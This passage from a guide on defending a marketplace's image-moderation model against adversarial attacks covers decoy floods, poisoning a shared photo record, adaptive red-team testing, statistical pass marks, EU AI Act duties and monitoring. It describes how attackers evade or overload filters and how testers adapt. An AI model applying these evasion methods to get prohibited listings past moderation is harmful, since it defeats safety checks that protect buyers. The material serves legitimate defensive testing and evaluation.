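The rival could also use a shared record to get a competitor's listing rejected. The rival could copy the photo of a competitor's lamp from its public listing and upload hundreds of slight variations. When the competitor lists the lamp again, its photo matches the suspicious series and the service rejects it. To prevent this, the marketplace can exempt the account that first published a photo, and penalise only the accounts that sent most of the series instead of every account with a match. The exemption should cover only matches with that account's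 own published photo, and the check for prohibited content should still apply, because an attacker could take over the account.

Automatic penalties should also be easy to reverse. Software can hold one listing or slow down an account's uploads, and leave the decision to close the account to a person. This gives attackers a few more attempts, but an honest seller who is wrongly flagged loses hours of trade rather than their business.

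Attackers can also overload the reviewers with false alerts. If each alert takes two minutes, 50 reviewers working eight hours can handle 12,000 a day, slightly more than the 10,899 in the base-rate example. If an attacker adds 5,000 harmless pictures a day that trigger alerts, the queue grows by 3,899 a day, and after a week it contains more than two days' work. Such pictures may be easy to make. When Lee and colleagues added random noise to harmless pictures, Blacklight flagged 97 of 100 series in one test and 76 of 100 in the other.

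The marketplace then has to choose between publishing listings unchecked, which lets the attacker's real listing through, and holding them, which hurts honest sellers. It can make the attack harder by limiting each account to three listings in the queue. The attacker would need 1,667 accounts to keep 5,000 decoys waiting, which would cost about $200 at 12 cents each or $8,300 at $5 each. The limit would also slow honest shops with large catalogues, so the marketplace could raise it for sellers whose earlier listings reviewers have approved.

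Reviewers could also judge a whole group of near-identical pictures at once. They should open several pictures from each group, because an attacker could hide one photo of a knife among hundreds of photos of lamps. If separate staff reviewed the most serious categories, such as child sexual abuse material, decoys in other categories would not delay those reviews.

### Which decisions need a person

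Human reviewers are a strong check on pixel changes calculated to fool the model, but are less useful against a convincing fake photo of a broken phone. They also tire, and those who see 11 false alarms for every real attack may start dismissing alerts too quickly. The marketplace can measure how often this happens by mixing in pictures whose correct answer it already knows, though reviewing them takes up some working time.

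Suppose 3 percent of refund claims are fraudulent, reviewers catch half of those, and each review costs $1. Reviewing a claim worth V dollars then saves 0.03 × 0.5 × V on average, which is more than the review costs for claims above about $67. If fraudsters learn of a fixed review threshold, they will file smaller claims, so the marketplace should also add up each buyer's claims over several months and review a random sample of small ones. For expensive goods, it can ask for the item back before paying. This stops many fraudulent claims even when the model and the reviewer miss the fake photo, but honest buyers have to pack up a broken product and wait longer for their money.

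Price is a poor guide to which goods need human review when a mistake could injure somebody. A $20 flick knife may deserve a review that a $200 lamp does not. For identity checks, a company can ask for a second kind of evidence, such as a live video call or a branch visit, before it opens an account that lets the customer borrow money. This is harder for honest applicants who live far from a branch or have a poor connection, so they need another way to prove who they are. It has to be equally strict, or fraudsters will use it too.

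## Testing the defended service and revising the threat model

Published results for a defence come from tests on other companies' models and pictures, and most cover that defence alone. A marketplace that combines several defences therefore has to run its own tests of the combination. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues observe that researchers have often published defences after testing them only against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences.

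### Permission before the first upload

The marketplace can authorise a test of its own software, but if it rents the model, the vendor's terms also apply. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* page lets customers run security tests on their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval for listed services. A thread on AWS's question site, *aws security@amazon*, quotes guidance that customers may not assess the security of the AWS services themselves. AWS's *load and penetration testing* page rules out all customer security tests of Connect Customer, which is not on the list.

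A marketplace that sends altered photos to Rekognition is arguably testing both its own system and Amazon's, so it should get written approval that names the accounts, the dates and the number of uploads. Similarly, Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, got Clarifai's permission to use its public service within a set budget before they attacked its celebrity recogniser.

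The tester should use only pictures that are legal to hold, and the site should hide test listings from shoppers. Reviewers shouldn't know which listings are tests, because they might examine those more carefully.

### Fixing the scenario and the success condition

Suppose the tester plays the seller of the flick knife, who has a photo app and no technical knowledge. The company could count the attack as successful if the listing is still up after 24 hours and at least two of three people, shown only the listing, recognise the item as a flick knife.

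Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. A company can avoid this problem by replacing "Our filter resists attacks" with a specific claim, such as "A seller with a photo app gets fewer than 5 percent of knives published." If a tester gets knives published by taking over an old account instead, the claim about photo apps still stands, but the company has found a scenario missing from its threat model.

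The condition about viewers prevents an unusable image from counting as a success. Without such a condition, a success rate can be meaningless, as the attack by Na and colleagues shows. Their attack starts from a picture of the celebrity whose name the attacker wants the service to return. An image generator then makes the face more and more like another person's, while the attack ensures that the service still returns the celebrity's name. The success rate is therefore 100 percent by design, even before the face has changed.

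Na and colleagues report how closely the finished face resembles the other person's. With about 20,000 queries, which would cost $20 at Clarifai's price, the similarity averaged 0.694 on Clarifai's service and 0.819 on their own laboratory model. They conclude that Clarifai's service was more robust, but they tried only five pairs of pictures on it. They also found that some finished images were unusable even when they were close to the goal by the generator's internal measure.

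### Unaltered images, then the normal entrance

The tester first uploads the unaltered photos. Suppose the filter lets through 60 of 400 knife photos. The tester reports those 60 as ordinary misses and tries the attack on the other 340. If the edits get 102 of these published, the attack success rate is 30 percent. Counting the 60 misses as successes would raise it to 162 of 400, or 40.5 percent.

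The tester also uploads ordinary photos, including some of bread knives and toy swords, because a defence that catches more weapons may also reject more of these. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how errors on ordinary images change as the company moves the threshold for rejecting suspicious images.

Testers should run the attack through ordinary seller accounts, with the usual file formats, upload limits and penalties. If the company exempts test accounts from bans to save time, it should record every ban they would have received.

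When an attack fails, the tester can switch off one defence at a time on a private copy of the service to find out which one stopped it. If the attack still fails with every defence off, the attack is probably faulty and the tester can't use the failure to judge the defences.

### Letting the tester adapt

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers attacked thirteen published defences. They read each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, studied its code and tested their ideas. In most cases they then wrote a new loss function for the attack, chose a method for minimising it, and repeated the process using what they had learned. Vassilev and colleagues report that the researchers got past all thirteen defences.

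On the marketplace, a tester who learns that the filter also checks a colour-inverted copy would drop inversion and try rotation. If the service detects attacks from query history, the tester would space out the uploads or make them less alike.

Researchers disagree about how much the tester should know. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers know exactly how the defence works, except for a small secret that the company can easily replace and nobody can work out from the service's replies. A score threshold is easy to replace but doesn't qualify, because a seller can find it by uploading pictures that score on either side of it. Eykholt and colleagues, as described earlier, think such assumptions credit attackers with too much.

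The company can run the test with two testers, one who gets only what the attacker profile allows and another who also gets the documentation and code. If the first succeeds on 2 percent of photos and the second on 40 percent, the service depends heavily on secrecy, and the company knows roughly how much a leak would help attackers.

### Signs of a flawed test

| Error | Sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
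| Testing the model alone | Success falls sharply when the tester uploads the same pictures as files | Count only uploads through the normal entrance |
| Counting images the service already got wrong | An attack that changes nothing appears to succeed | Set aside the ordinary misses first |
| Using one fixed attack | A simpler attack succeeds where this one failed | Let the tester adapt and try different kinds of attack |
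| Accepting unusable images | Viewers can't tell what is for sale | Have people check each success |

Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether an attack failed because of its own flaws. The attack should succeed more often as the perturbation budget grows. If doubling the number of steps changes the result, the attack had stopped too early. A tester who has the model's parameters should do better than one who sees only its replies.

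Another check is to run the attack with a very large perturbation limit. If each pixel value may change by half its range, the tester can turn any photo into the same plain grey rectangle, so no model can do better than guess. If the filter still tells knives from lamps at that limit, the attack isn't working.

They also expect repeated gradient steps to work better than a single step. This check applies only when the tester has the model, because Mao and colleagues found that single-step attacks transferred better to cloud services than multi-step ones.

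### Reporting success, cost, time and detection together

Ranking attacks by success rate alone can put them in the wrong order. In an invented example, a tester tries two attacks on the same 300 photos, all of which the filter caught before either attack.

| | Ordinary edits | Attack practised on the vendor's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Photos published | 24 (8%) | 36 (12%) |
| Accounts closed | 120 | 90 |
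| Cost per published photo, accounts at $5 | $25.63 | $21.25 |
| Cost per published photo, accounts at 12 cents | $1.23 | $9.05 |
| Typical preparation time per photo | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Published photos that staff found within a week | 18 of 24 | 9 of 36 |

The practised attack succeeds more often and is harder to detect, but ordinary edits cost much less when accounts are cheap. At $5 an account, neither attack is profitable for a seller who earns $20 per listing.

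Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting success image by image. If both attacks succeeded on the same six photos, then 54 of the 300, or 18 percent, are vulnerable to at least one attack. Averaging the two success rates would give 10 percent, which understates what an attacker with both methods could do.

Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to evaluate robustness and accuracy together, so a report on the service's robustness should also include its errors on ordinary photos.

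### What 300 failures prove

Suppose one attack fails on all 300 photos. If its true success rate were p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, this gives 0.99 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. When there are some successes, the limit is the value of p at which that many or fewer would occur only 5 percent of the time.

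| Trials | Successes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The trials have to be independent. Thirty edits of each of ten knife photos also make 300 uploads, but if all the edits of one photo tend to fail together, the test is closer to ten trials, for which the upper limit is 26 percent.

Even a limit based on 300 separate photos applies only to the attack and kind of photo tested. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who deliberately searches for it may find it. A new attack can have a completely different success rate, as with the new kind of image file that got past all six moderation services.

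### Setting a pass mark from tolerable harm

Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation about how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. The company has to decide. If it can tolerate harm H a month from N attempts, and each success causes harm h, the highest acceptable success rate is

p = H / (N · h).

The invented marketplace faces 2,000 evasion attempts a month, and each success costs it $15. If it can tolerate losing $1,500 a month, at most 5 percent of attempts can succeed. The limit for injuries is stricter. If one serious injury occurs per 10,000 listings published through evasion, and the marketplace tolerates one such injury in ten years, at most 4.2 percent of its 24,000 attempts a year can succeed. The defended service must therefore keep the success rate to 4.2 percent or lower to pass the test.

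The upper limit from the test, not just the observed rate, should be below that mark. With 300 trials, the service passes if at most six attacks succeed. The undefended marketplace, where about 32 percent of attempts succeed, would fail by a wide margin. A second mark should cap the rejections of honest listings, or the service could pass by rejecting everything.

Testing can't prove that a defence is reliable enough for the most serious content. If a company could accept only one successful attack in 100,000 attempts, it would need about 300,000 independent trials without a success to show that the defence met that limit. Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing before launch useful, since it can lead to attacks requiring more effort than many attackers will make. But they advise organisations to consider further measures where the stakes are high, and for the most serious content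 those would include human review.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state their accuracy, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page (copy from April 2026). Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical pass mark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis by Nolte et al., identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards and measurement methods that would support them.

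In July 2026, after delays in preparing standards and national assessment arrangements, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). High-risk duties due to apply from 2 August 2026 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Outdoor Group's *AI Omnibus Act enters into force* (2026). The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. A marketplace's photo filter doesn't obviously fit any of these, but image recognition used in a credit assessment might.

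### Monitoring the service in use

The marketplace needs to check the listings it accepted for prohibited ones it missed. Random checks find few of them. If 647 of a million listings are prohibited ones that got through, a random sample of 2,000 would contain one or two. Reviewers will probably find more by concentrating on listings that scored just below the threshold or came from new accounts or sellers with earlier rejections, but some random checks should continue in case attackers learn to avoid those groups.

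Reviewing uncertain cases can also reveal attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the phishing study, Apruzzese and colleagues found that 100 of the 4,600 samples the detector had marked uncertain, or about 2 percent, were adversarial examples.

The company can also upload a fixed set of ordinary and altered photos every week. A sudden change in the scores may mean that the vendor has updated the model without notice. The fixed set covers only old attacks, so the tester should add new ones from reported listings and published research. Staff should also track successful appeals, complaints, alerts and the price of accounts.

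### Events that require a revision

| Event | Effect on the threat model | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Old scores and thresholds may no longer apply | Unaltered images, then every attack |
| Changed reply format | An attacker may learn more from each upload | Query attacks and their costs |
| Public release of the encoder | Outsiders can calculate its gradients | Attacks that use the encoder as a substitute |
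| New way to profit | More people have a reason to attack, and each may spend more | Profit estimates, the pass mark and the choice of attacks |

The last event is the easiest for engineers to miss, because nothing in the software changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, whose face-recognition service several US state workforce agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The attackers used methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, and they aimed to claim unemployment benefits that governments had introduced as COVID relief.

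A marketplace could face a smaller version of this if it raised its limit for automatic refunds from $50 to $500. The model and the measured attack success rate would stay the same, but each fake photo could earn an attacker ten times as much. If attempts also doubled, the harm could be 20 times as large, and the highest attack success rate allowed in testing would have to fall to a twentieth of its old value to keep total harm constant.
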